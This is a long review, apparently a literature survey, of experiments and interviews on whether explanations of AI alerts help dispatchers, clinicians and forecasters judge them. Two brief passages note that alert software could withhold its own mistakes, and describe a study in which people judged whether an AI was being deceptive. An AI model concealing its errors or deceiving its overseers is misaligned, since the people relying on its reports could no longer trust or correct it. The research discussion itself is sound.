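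For rare emergencies, this could be a bad trade. In the example of 100 alerts, the operator could correct 8 missed emergencies but could also spoil 72 correct judgments. At the rates in the table, showing similar photographs rather than advice alone would correct about 0.6 more missed emergencies and spoil about 7 more correct judgments. A service would accept that only if it considered a missed emergency at least 11 times as bad as a needless response. The calculation is rough because each person saw only five pieces of wrong advice.

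In a second part of the experiment, people predicted what the AI would answer. When the AI was wrong and the similar photographs clearly pointed to its answer, people predicted that answer much better from the photographs than from highlights. Yet in the first part, the photographs had made people more likely to accept wrong advice, so helping people predict the AI's answer evidently does not necessarily help them judge whether it is right.

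The results are roughly the reverse of those in Prinster's experiment with physicians, who agreed with the AI more when shown boxes on an X-ray than when shown a similar X-ray. Choosing an alert format based on either experiment alone would be risky.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested counterfactual explanations, which show what would have to change for the model to give a different answer. For a deterioration alert, a counterfactual might be that the software would not have raised the alert if the patient's breathing rate had been 16. An interval version would give a range, such as 12 to 18.

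In the experiment, 236 people estimated house prices with an AI's help. Some saw no explanation, and the others saw SHAP scores, a single counterfactual or an interval counterfactual. Only the interval group made significantly better estimates than the group without explanations. In a later round, everyone chose whether to make each estimate themselves or leave it to the AI, and again only the interval group chose the AI significantly more often than the group without explanations. The difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about the house.

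The three types of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, although Röber and colleagues call intervals clearly superior. People who saw intervals were also no better at predicting the AI's estimate for a new house. The AI usually estimated prices better than the participants did, so relying on it more was generally sensible. But the researchers did not vary its accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether intervals would help people tell when to stop relying on it, which an operator who gets many false alerts needs to know.

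### Pooled estimates

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues averaged the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI, with or without explanations. On average, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% range 0.07 to 0.39). Together they tended to do better than the person alone when the person was the better of the two, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. It isn't obvious which is better in an emergency service, because Copenhagen's software recognized more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, but most of its alerts were false.

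Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable an AI was and how much people trusted it. They conclude that explainability contributes to trust but isn't the main influence on it. In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who trusted the AI more used the underlying evidence less (r = −.29).

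The most recent meta-analysis on performance is Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, which covers 33 studies of tasks with right and wrong answers. The table includes I², the share of the variation between studies' results that chance can't account for. The average effect depends heavily on the comparison:

| Comparison | Participants | Average effect, in standard deviations | 95% range | I² |
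|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no AI | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 86% |
| AI with explanations against AI alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 50% |

The second row shows the effect of the explanations alone. In Casolin's group without explanations, the standard deviation of people's final accuracy was about 19 percentage points. Converted to percentage points with that figure, the effect of AI with explanations is a gain in accuracy of about 10 points, less than 2 of which come from the explanations.

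Even the overall effect of 0.09 may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from unclear randomization or selective reporting. The effect was 0.28 in studies at high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those at low risk, and this last effect could be due to chance (p = .38). Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant (p = .06). Schemmer and colleagues' earlier meta-analysis of nine articles also found a small effect that could be due to chance.

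The average effect did not differ significantly between types of explanation. It was 0.11 for feature scores, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Haag suggests that an explanation's fit with the task matters more than its type. Cohen's experiments are consistent with this, because written explanations helped with written arguments but not with visual puzzles.

The variation in the second comparison came mostly from a few unusual results. When Haag removed five of them, I² fell from 50% to 15% and the average stayed at about 0.10. The near-zero average therefore probably doesn't hide large benefits in some settings and harm in others. Most of the remaining studies are consistent with a small effect, and explanations that help as much as the AI-written ones did on the LSAT seem to be exceptions.

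These averages also combine cases where the AI's advice was right with cases where it was wrong, because Haag measured performance as the share of all decisions that were correct. The averages may not apply when most alerts are false. Haag could not test whether the AI's accuracy mattered, because most of the studies didn't report the necessary figures.

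## What responders and clinicians say about explanations

Most clinicians who talk to researchers about explanations say they want them, although explanations add little to the accuracy of people's decisions on average. Interviews and surveys are good evidence of what people want from a tool and believe about it, but much weaker evidence of what they would do when an alert appears.

### Intensive-care staff on deterioration alerts

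The most detailed interviews about alerts come from Australia. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses who worked in intensive care. Half had more than 20 years' experience. The interviews lasted up to an hour and focused on software that predicts up to eight hours ahead whether a patient's vital signs will set off the hospital's ordinary warning system.

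Participants worked through two cases on a prototype screen. In both, the software had correctly predicted that the patient would deteriorate, and the screen listed the three main factors behind the prediction according to each of two explanation methods. For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that triggered the hospital's alarm, but the second method did not list that sign. For the other patient, both methods listed the sign that triggered the alarm but ranked it differently.

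Data scientists often run into this disagreement problem, but it hardly bothered the clinicians. Six of them cared more about accurate predictions than accurate explanations. A senior nurse would "probably always take that seriously" if the software flagged a patient, even with a poor explanation, because finding out what was wrong was the staff's job. Three participants pointed out that different pieces of evidence can lead to the same decision. But three warned that ambiguous factors could cause confusion, and a senior doctor said that information out of context might be enough "to make me less certain".

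This attitude makes sense in intensive care. Twelve of the 14 saw an alert as a prompt to review the patient, and a nurse can do that at the bedside whichever factors the screen lists. Dispatchers work away from the scene, so they cannot check an alert in person.

Both cases contained only correct alerts. Rahman and colleagues chose them partly to test for under-reliance, that is, whether clinicians would reject a good prediction because of a bad explanation. The study therefore couldn't show how the same people would treat a plausible explanation for a false alert, such as "fast breathing" from a sensor that has slipped. One senior doctor said that a plausible explanation would "obviously" prompt a rethink. Rethinking is wise only if plausible explanations are less common with false alerts than with correct ones, which the study couldn't test. A nurse who takes every alert seriously, whatever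 the explanation, isn't using explanations to weed out false alarms.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when clinicians first use a tool and less once they are used to it. Eleven participants said their trust would grow with repeated use, consistent performance and the chance to see how patients fared. This forecast is plausible, but none of the participants had used AI-driven decision support, and each was interviewed only once. Three had no experience with computerized decision support of any kind because their current systems were on paper. If the forecast is right, it also points to a risk, because a nurse who stops reading the explanations after a month of good alerts won't notice when one of them indicates a faulty sensor.

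The idea that junior staff need explanations most also rests on little evidence here. Two participants raised it, and only three of the 14 had less than ten years' experience. The experiments with clinicians are better evidence, because less experienced people gained the most in them.

Twelve participants said they would trust a tool more if its reasoning matched their own. But an alert is most valuable when the clinician has missed something. A nurse who already suspects an infection learns little from a screen listing the signs that led to that suspicion.

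### Which format cardiologists prefer

Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, compared three formats in interviews with 12 German cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and an internist. The prototype estimates from seven blood values whether a patient's heart failure is about to worsen sharply, and alerts the cardiologist when the risk passes 67%. Everyone saw the same patient and the same prediction, explained in three ways:

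- a SHAP bar chart
- a table of three counterfactuals, each showing blood values that would have lowered the predicted risk
- a rule from a method called Anchors, which gave thresholds for two blood values that together put the risk between 67% and 100%

Twelve of the 15 ranked the SHAP chart first, mostly because they could take it in at a glance. Ten ranked the rule last. The internist, who already knew those two values mattered, said, "I don't need the AI to restate it." But two people ranked the rule first, and eight wanted some combination of formats. One cardiologist suggested showing the SHAP chart by default and the counterfactuals on a click. Haas and colleagues recommend much the same, since no single format met everyone's needs.

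Cardiologists who praise bar charts in a half-hour interview may not open them when they are busy at work. Radiologists in the mammogram experiment rarely looked at the bar charts they were given, though they also had an image and a heat map to look at, and bar charts may suit blood tests better.

### Why stated trust can mislead

*Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (Khalid, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) describes software that detects irregular heartbeats from a wearable sensor and uses a language model to turn the SHAP scores into a short written report. In a survey of 12 cardiologists who read sample reports, 11 agreed that the reports increased their trust in the predictions, and 9 said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid.

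The two sample reports in the paper both explain correct predictions, one of a normal heartbeat and one of an abnormal one, and Khalid and colleagues describe no reports on wrong predictions. Cardiologists have good reason to approve of a sound explanation for a correct prediction, but they might approve just as readily of a convincing explanation for a wrong one, and the survey could not test this. Only seven of the 12 respondents agreed that the reports offered new clinical insights, so at least four trusted the predictions more without agreeing that they had learned anything new. Khalid and colleagues say that the survey directly addresses the black-box problem, but they also describe it, accurately, as formative feedback and not clinical validation.

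People can also be satisfied with an explanation they haven't understood. The German interviews show this unusually well, because Haas and colleagues recorded confusion as well as approval:

| Of 15 participants | Ranked it first | Said it helped them understand the prediction | Showed confusion about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | 12 | 14 | 7 |
| Counterfactuals | 1 | 12 | 6 |
| Anchors rule | 2 | 10 | 4 |

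At least six people must have both said the SHAP chart helped them understand and been confused by part of it. One cardiologist said they did not know what a SHAP value was. A brief explanation resolved this, but a clinician on a ward won't have a researcher to ask. Six participants mistook the three rows of counterfactuals for measurements over time, even after a short introduction to the format.

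One cardiologist misread the counterfactuals in a more dangerous way, saying that they showed "which therapeutic paths we should pursue" to lower the patient's risk. They don't show this, because changing a blood value may lower the model's estimate without making the patient any better. Another cardiologist saw the problem at once and worried that a colleague might order a transfusion just to raise the patient's hemoglobin.

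Nine participants also spoke favorably of the SHAP chart as a guide to the prediction's accuracy, and 11 said it would help them judge when to trust the software. But they had seen only one prediction, so they could not know whether the chart would look different when the software was wrong.

The people who agree to be interviewed may also not be typical. Rahman and colleagues started with current and former collaborators, who suggested others. Haas and colleagues recruited through professional networks and acknowledge that people with an interest in digital health may be overrepresented, although eight of the 15 interviewees had never used AI at work. One of their two interviewers had also helped to develop the prototype, which may have discouraged criticism. Clinicians who think such tools are a waste of time are probably the least likely to agree to an interview, but a hospital that buys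 the tool will have to train them too.

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies and found that explanations raised trust in five. Two studies had mixed results, and three found no effect or reached no clear conclusion. These results are less favorable than the cardiologists' enthusiasm would suggest, and the evidence is weak. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias, and one of the five positive ones didn't clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured their trust. None of the ten tried to establish how much trust the AI deserved, so even where explanations reliably raised trust, clinicians could have ended up trusting the AI too much.

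Two studies in the review show that trust and behavior can diverge. In a study by Naiseh and colleagues, 41 medical practitioners used AI advice on chemotherapy prescriptions. They were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them spot the incorrect ones. In the X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, arrows on the image made non-specialist physicians agree more often with correct advice. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the arrows had no meaningful effect on how much those physicians trusted the advice or how confident they were in their own diagnoses. A questionnaire alone would therefore have missed the change in their behavior.

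### Emergency nurses and dispatchers

Emergency triage nurses do work that is much closer to a dispatcher's. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* (Jiang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 162 of them at nine hospitals in Shanghai. All had used the same AI tool at work for at least three months. The tool reads a patient's vital signs and main complaint and recommends one of four levels of urgency, which the nurse can accept or override. The researchers invited every eligible nurse and got usable answers from 83%, so they largely avoided hearing only from enthusiasts, though the hospitals were early adopters.

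Nurses who thought the tool explained its recommendations well had more favorable attitudes toward it. With the other factors held equal, a rise of one standard deviation in perceived explainability was associated with a rise of 0.39 in attitude. The corresponding figures were 0.48 for how well the tool fitted their work and 0.40 for how safe they felt from blame if they questioned or overrode it. Nurses with more favorable attitudes also had a stronger intention to keep using the tool.

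These are associations between answers that the same people gave at the same time. A nurse who likes the tool for its speed may also rate its explanations generously. The survey also didn't measure whether nurses with favorable attitudes were better at rejecting wrong recommendations. It does suggest that a hospital may gain little from improving the explanations if it still blames nurses for overriding the tool.

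Dispatchers seem more cautious about where AI should be used. Carey reports that respondents to the December 2026 survey of emergency communications staff said AI should start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and broadly agreed that it would never replace human public safety workers. A cardiac arrest alert on a live call is very different from that work. Better explanations might make dispatchers more comfortable with such alerts, but their views on which jobs AI should do first aren't evidence that they would.

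### Workflow, accountability and justifying a decision

Experiments rarely test whether an explanation fits the user's job, and the interviews are much more informative about this. Ten of the Australian participants wanted alerts to show useful data such as trends in vital signs. A senior nurse saw no value in listing a patient's length of stay, since staff already know that longer stays bring more complications. SHAP would still put length of stay at the top of the chart if it changed the model's output the most. One of the German cardiologists said that a risk of 83% meant little alone, but that a tenfold rise would be a reason to phone the patient immediately. Another objected that a range of 67% to 100% didn't help in deciding which of two patients to see first.

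The requests also conflict. Seven of the Australians wanted explanations to be short and optional, while nine wanted the software to take in more of the patient's history and circumstances. Letting users open further detail partly satisfies both requests, but only for people who have time to open it.

Interviews also show how an alert affects people other than the one who receives it. A junior doctor in the Australian study predicted that such tools would become "bargaining chips" between clinical teams, because people trust data in black and white over someone's gut feeling. Only one participant raised this, but an experiment with one person at a screen would not detect it. Explanations could make staff readier to follow alerts they privately doubt, because a nurse who follows a false alert can point to the listed reasons afterward, while one who overrides an alert has only their own judgment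 to offer. The Shanghai nurses' concern with blame is consistent with this, since they remain responsible for the final decision and may have to justify it either way.

Explanations can also help people justify decisions they have already made. Some of the German participants could imagine showing the SHAP chart to patients or colleagues. One cardiologist thought the two-value rule, the least popular format overall, would work well in a discharge letter or a note to a family doctor because it was short. Similarly, a dispatcher who has already decided to send an advanced crew might find the highlighted words "collapsed" and "snoring" a useful summary to pass on, even if they played no part in the decision.

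## Explanations that users can check

An explanation can direct users to evidence about the emergency, which they can judge without knowing how the model works. A bar chart or heat map describes the model instead.

In the example of the father who has collapsed in the kitchen, one version of the screen shows a bar chart whose longest bar reads "caller's words, 62%". The chart tells the dispatcher that the software relied mostly on what the son said, but not whether the man's heart has stopped. Another version plays the four seconds of speech that raised the alert and prompts the dispatcher to ask whether the patient is breathing normally. The dispatcher can dismiss the alert if the voice comes from a television. If the son is describing a snore, the dispatcher can ask the question, and the son can look at his father to answer it.

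The clip lets the dispatcher check what the software detected. It was already part of the call, though the dispatcher may have missed it, so only the son's answer is new evidence.

### The argument for verifiability

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that explanations improve decisions about individual cases only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. Their strict standard for improvement is that the person and the AI together must do better than either would alone.

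Their main example is a maze. If an AI says only that a maze has a way out, a person has to solve the maze to find out whether that's true. If the AI also draws the route, the person can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. Many problems in computer science are also slow to solve but quick to check.

Even an AI that is usually wrong can help if people can check its answers. Fok and Weld imagine a task with 1,000 possible answers, where the AI is right 10% of the time and a person working alone is right 80% of the time. If the person can always recognize a correct AI answer, and otherwise solves the problem alone, their combined accuracy is

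$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.82.$$

The gain is small, but following this AI without checking would give an accuracy of 10%. The example is encouraging because most emergency alerts for rare events are false, but it assumes that checks never fail and take no time or effort.

Feature attributions seldom allow this kind of check. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI wrongly labels a film review as positive and highlights phrases that praise the special effects and the theme. The review does contain those phrases, but it goes on to call the film terrible. Even when attributions expose a serious fault in the model, the model's answer may still be right, so the user has to solve the problem from scratch.

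Fok and Weld conclude that, for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than verifiability. If an AI guessed the exit of a maze and worked out a route afterward, the route would prove the answer just as well. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that unfaithful explanations can hide a model's failures and make people overconfident in it. This is a serious problem for a service deciding whether to keep a system, but less serious for a dispatcher who can check an alert by asking the caller.

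To support their theory, Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results. In all five where the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in three of the other 24, but in those three, people given only the AI's answers and confidence scores also did better than either alone.

The pattern is striking, but it is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. Fok and Weld judged which explanations were verifiable after the studies' results were public. All five successes came from mazes, trivia and other questions with definite answers, while the failures included predicting crime and prices and choosing treatments for sepsis. The two groups of tasks differ in many ways besides how easily people can check an answer.

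### When people bother to check

People may not check an answer even when they can. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose that people weigh the effort of checking against the effort of doing the task alone and the risk of accepting the AI's answer. If checking takes about as much work as the task, people will often skip it. Explanations should therefore reduce over-reliance most when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

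The team tested this in five studies with 731 online workers, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. In most of the studies, the AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could catch the mistake.

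The table shows how much each change reduced over-reliance, measured on the scale of the team's statistical model, not in percentage points. If a range includes zero, the change may have had no effect.

| Comparison | Estimated reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted route or suggestion only, easy mazes | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Highlighted route or suggestion only, medium mazes | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
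| Highlighted route or suggestion only, hard mazes | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Highlighted route or written directions, hard mazes | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Bonus of 50 cents or 1 cent per correct answer, hard mazes | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

The comparison with written directions is the most useful for alert designers. The directions ("left, up, right" and so on) described the same route as the highlighting but were tedious to follow across a large maze. People who got them over-relied on the AI about as much as people who got no explanation. An explanation can therefore contain everything users need to catch a mistake without reducing over-reliance.

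Another study measured how much people valued the explanations. Participants could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer if they also received an explanation. They gave up about 19 more credits for highlighted routes than for written directions.

The theory also predicted a benefit in medium mazes, but Vasconcelos and colleagues didn't find one. They suggest that those mazes weren't hard enough. They may be right, but the theory doesn't specify in advance how hard a task must be for a benefit to appear, so it's difficult to disprove.

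In the most striking result, over-reliance fell to zero when the route turned blue where it crossed a wall. Only 15 people saw this version, with three wrong suggestions each, so the true rate could still be as high as about 8%. The design is also unrealistic for an alert, because software that could mark its own mistakes could withhold them instead.

Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that their mazes were low-stakes and had certain answers, and that the explanations were perfect.

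### Objections

Explanations can be useful even if nobody checks them. Fok and Weld accept that when an AI outperforms people but the law requires a person to decide, an explanation that makes people trust the AI can bring the joint performance of person and AI closer to that of the AI alone. Telling people to follow the AI could have much the same effect, though.

Learning is a better example. Fok and Weld note that explanations can pass on patterns an AI has found. A dispatcher who spends a quiet hour listening to clips from last month's alerts might learn what gasping in cardiac arrest sounds like and recognize it in a call that the software misses.

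Fok and Weld's standard may be too strict as well. Suppose that dispatchers alone recognize 60% of emergencies, the software alone recognizes 80%, and an explanation raises their joint performance from 65% to 75%. The explanation fails this standard because the software alone would do better, but it still helps many patients if the service would never let the software decide alone.

The theory also risks being circular, because an explanation that shows whether an answer is right will, almost by definition, help people choose the right answer. To test the theory, researchers would need to rate how checkable an explanation is before they see whether it helps, for example by timing how long people take to find a planted error.

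The hardest objection for an emergency service to answer comes from defenders of validation, who say the dispatcher can ask about breathing without any explanation. A fair test would compare an alert alone, an alert with the question, and an alert with the question and the clip. If the clip added nothing, the service could drop it and save the four seconds.

### Tests of evidence and sub-questions

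In *Show me the evidence*, 208 online workers saw an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims and decided whether to use each verdict or do more research. Everyone could open the two documents that each verdict was based on. One group also got written reasons for the verdict, and another got reasons for the AI's uncertainty.

| | Used correct verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the documents |
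|---|---|---|---|
| No written reasons | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The written reasons had no detectable effect on how often people used the AI's verdicts (p = .164). Sensitivity (d′), calculated from these averages, was about 1.0 in all three groups. The reasons seem to have replaced some reading of the documents without making people better or worse at telling correct verdicts from wrong ones. The experiment can't show how much the documents helped, because no group went without them.

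The study suggests that people will look at evidence if it's close at hand. Almost two-thirds of the participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies where the evidence was behind links to other sites, people clicked only 10% to 28% of the time. People would probably watch a clip more often if it played on the alert screen than if it were in a separate program. But these participants had up to five minutes per claim and no caller waiting, and they still relied on more than a third of the wrong verdicts.

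Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied people with much more expertise in their task. They organized a team trivia tournament for 23 experienced players. In one part of each game, a team answered a question, saw answers, confidence scores and explanations from two AI systems, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Always picking the better of the two AI answers would have scored 77.6%, so the teams met Fok and Weld's strict standard.

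When an explanation cited specific clues from the question, teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often. This is promising but only a correlation, because the AI systems wrote their own explanations, and those that cited clues may also have been better in other ways or accompanied easier questions. An observer who coded recordings of the games attributed only 4.4% of the revisions that teams made with AI help to explanations, and 54.8% to agreement between the AI systems.

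The players also responded to superficial signs of evidence. Quotations were among the best predictors of which explanation they would choose, while the best predictors of a correct answer were an understanding of the question and coherent reasoning in the explanation. Only grounding in evidence was among the top six predictors of both the players' choices and correct answers. Quotations are useful because people can check them, but an explanation for a wrong answer can also include them.

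Software can ask people to supply part of an answer instead of showing them evidence for it. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using questions where an AI was least confident. Members of the public answered 28.4% of these questions correctly alone and 38.3% when they saw the AI's two most likely answers with brief reasons. The gain was 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the 5.3-point gain could be due to chance. The researchers see this pattern as a sign of over-reliance.

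Other participants got each question broken into parts and answered the parts that the AI was unsure of. Their results didn't show the same gap between cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong. Xu and colleagues suggest that this was because these participants answered without seeing the AI's answers. But elsewhere they write that participants saw the AI's proposed answers to the parts, so it's unclear whether hiding them made the difference. The final test also had only 122 questions, so a modest gap could have gone unnoticed.

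Sub-questions raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but lowered it by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions. They made no difference when people had to judge whether an AI was being deceptive. Xu and colleagues found that the software had split those conversations by topic, producing sub-questions about subjects such as gardening advice and none about whether the AI was acting suspiciously. Software that prompts dispatchers could fail in the same way, by producing questions about the patient's age or medical history when the decision depends on breathing.

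### Deciding first and seeing both sides

Some designs make it harder to accept an AI's answer without thinking, for example by requiring users to commit to their own answer first or wait for the AI's. Vasconcelos and colleagues summarize an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which such designs led people to accept fewer wrong predictions but also fewer right ones. People also performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

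For a cardiac arrest alert, accepting fewer predictions, both correct and incorrect, could do more harm than good. Requiring dispatchers to record a judgment before they see any alert would also take time on all the calls that never produce an alert.

Another proposal, called evaluative AI, is to present evidence for and against each possibility without recommending one. The screen might list "collapsed" and "noisy breathing" as evidence of cardiac arrest, and "caller says he moved his arm" as evidence against it. This would prevent the mistake in the film review example, where the AI showed only the praise. But people may not weigh the two sides equally. When participants in Xu's experiment saw two possible answers, they tended to fix on the first and discount the second, even when the second was right.

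Professionals have tried versions of both ideas in the sleep-scoring experiment and in the two medical imaging studies where explanations protected clinicians from wrong predictions. These results are more relevant to responders than the maze or fact-checking results, but the clinicians and scorers were not handling live emergencies.

### Naming the cause of a flood

Flood forecasters can compare a forecast with snow, soil and rain measurements. *Context-Aware Concept Distillation for Trustworthy Flood Prediction* (Levinkopf, Morin and Goldman, 2026) presents a method that could make this easier. The method starts with a neural network that predicts river flow from a year of daily data on 14 weather and soil variables and from 51 fixed features of the river basin, such as its slope. SHAP produces more than 5,000 scores for the daily data alone, too many for a forecaster to read.

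The researchers summarized the scores over seven periods, from the last three days to almost a year earlier, and used a computer to group high-flow days with similar patterns. They gave the six resulting groups names such as "delayed snowmelt", "wet-soil storms" and "convective flash flood". They then trained a simpler model to reproduce the network's predictions from these six causes, adjusting for the features of each basin.

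A named cause is much easier to check than a list of scores. If a flood warning lists delayed snowmelt as the cause and there's no snow in the hills, either the data or the model is wrong. Finding snow shows only that the cause is possible, and the river may still stay well below the level in the warning.

So far the method has passed only a test of how closely it reproduces the network's predictions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always predicting the average, the simpler model's median score across 5,203 basins was 0.70. The network scored about 0.60 against measured river flow, so a model that copies it closely can still be wrong about the flow. Levinkopf and colleagues warn of "interpretable misinformation", in which a systematic error comes with a plausible cause, and recommend considering each explanation alongside the size of the model's past errors.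 A hydrologist on the team checked the names against samples of the data, but no forecaster or emergency manager has used them to judge a warning.

### Seattle's plan for checking transcripts

Seattle Fire Department has planned a pilot in which paramedics will check AI output against its source. It was due to start in August 2026 and last at least six months. The software, also from Corti, is for writing medical records and raises no alerts. The plan has four steps:

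1. The paramedic takes notes as usual, and these remain the authoritative record.
2. An app transcribes the conversation with the patient, and the paramedic corrects the transcript.
3. A language model picks out details such as blood pressure and medicines, and links each one to the transcript.
4. The paramedic checks the details and copies them into the patient's record.

The links should make some errors easy to catch. If the software lists a medicine that the patient only mentioned having stopped, the paramedic can find the sentence in seconds. But an allergy that the software left out has no link, so the paramedic would have to notice the omission from the notes or reread the transcript. According to the plan, the pilot does not include recording. If so, a paramedic who doubts the transcript can't replay the conversation and has to rely on notes and memory.

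There are no results yet. The department hopes the software will save time and make records more accurate, but these aims may conflict because checking everything twice takes time. The department could test whether the checks work by counting how many of the software's errors paramedics correct and how many reach the patient's record.

### Where checks can fail

Even genuine evidence can mislead people when software selects it. The four-second clip is the part of the call that triggered the alert, so it will usually sound like a cardiac arrest, in false alarms as well as true ones. On its own, it may be little better than an explanation that convinces people in 90% of true alerts and 80% of false ones. Also playing the moment that most lowered the score would give a fairer picture but take longer.

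A caller's answer can also be wrong, as it was in some of the cardiac arrests that the Copenhagen software missed. If the son says that his father isn't breathing, the dispatcher has strong reason to act, but a report that he is breathing is weaker evidence against an arrest because the son may be mistaking gasps for breathing. Fok and Weld's maze has the same limitation, because a route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that there's no way out. A dispatcher who treats every reassuring answer as conclusive could dismiss a correct alert.

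Some predictions can't be checked at the time of the decision. Nobody can observe next week's wildfire, or whether a patient will deteriorate tonight. Fok and Weld give the example of two people with identical loan applications, only one of whom repays. No explanation based on the applications could distinguish them. People can still check whether the data are right, as a nurse does by counting breaths when a sensor may have slipped. This catches faulty readings, but it won't reveal that a model has misjudged accurate ones.

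### Whether a 15-second check pays

Checks also take time, and whether they are worth it depends on how many mistakes they prevent. Suppose that 18 of 100 alerts are true cardiac arrests, and that the dispatcher can play the clip and ask about breathing in 15 seconds. The calculation needs some further assumptions:

- The dispatcher acts on 17 of the 18 true alerts and 20 of the 82 false ones after the check, the same as with explanation B in the earlier example.
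- Without the check, the dispatcher acts at once on 15 true alerts and 30 false ones.
- A missed arrest is as bad as M needless dispatches.
- Each minute of delay does a tenth of the harm of missing the arrest, so 15 seconds does 2.5% of it.
- No other caller has to wait because of the check.

With the check, the dispatcher misses one arrest, delays the response to 17 others and makes 20 needless dispatches. The total harm, measured in needless dispatches, is

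$$M + 17 \times 0.025M + 20 = 1.425M + 20.$$

| | Harm if M = 10 | Harm if M = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Act on every alert at once | 82 | 82 |
| Use judgment without the check | 60 | 180 |
| Check for 15 seconds, then decide | 34 | 91 |

Under these assumptions, the check is always better than unaided judgment, but it is better than acting on every alert only if M is below about 44. If a missed arrest is as bad as fifty needless dispatches, for example, the service should tell dispatchers to act on every alert immediately.

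The result depends heavily on how well the check works. If one more true alert failed it, leaving 16, the limit would fall from 44 to about 26. Speed matters less, since an instant check would raise the limit only to 62. The dispatcher could also send the crew immediately and recall it if the alert fails the check. Even if that removed all the harm of the delay, and a recalled crew counted a tenth as much as a full needless trip, the limit would be about 56.

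The extra work would be light in a service like Copenhagen's. Its software flagged about a dozen calls a day during the trial, so checking them all would take about three minutes a day. In an overloaded service, though, even a short check could leave another caller waiting.

Checking an alert is more valuable when acting on a false one is dangerous. A needless ambulance trip wastes a crew's time, but a false gun alert can bring armed police to a student, as it did in Baltimore County. Taking 15 seconds to check the image behind a gun alert could easily be worthwhile, provided the result reaches whoever is about to call the police.

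The figures of 17 and 20 are assumptions, since nobody has measured them for this kind of check. Playing clips from old alerts to dispatchers would show how well they judge the clips. Measuring the effect of asking about breathing would take a randomized trial on live alerts, because the callers from old alerts can't answer a new question.
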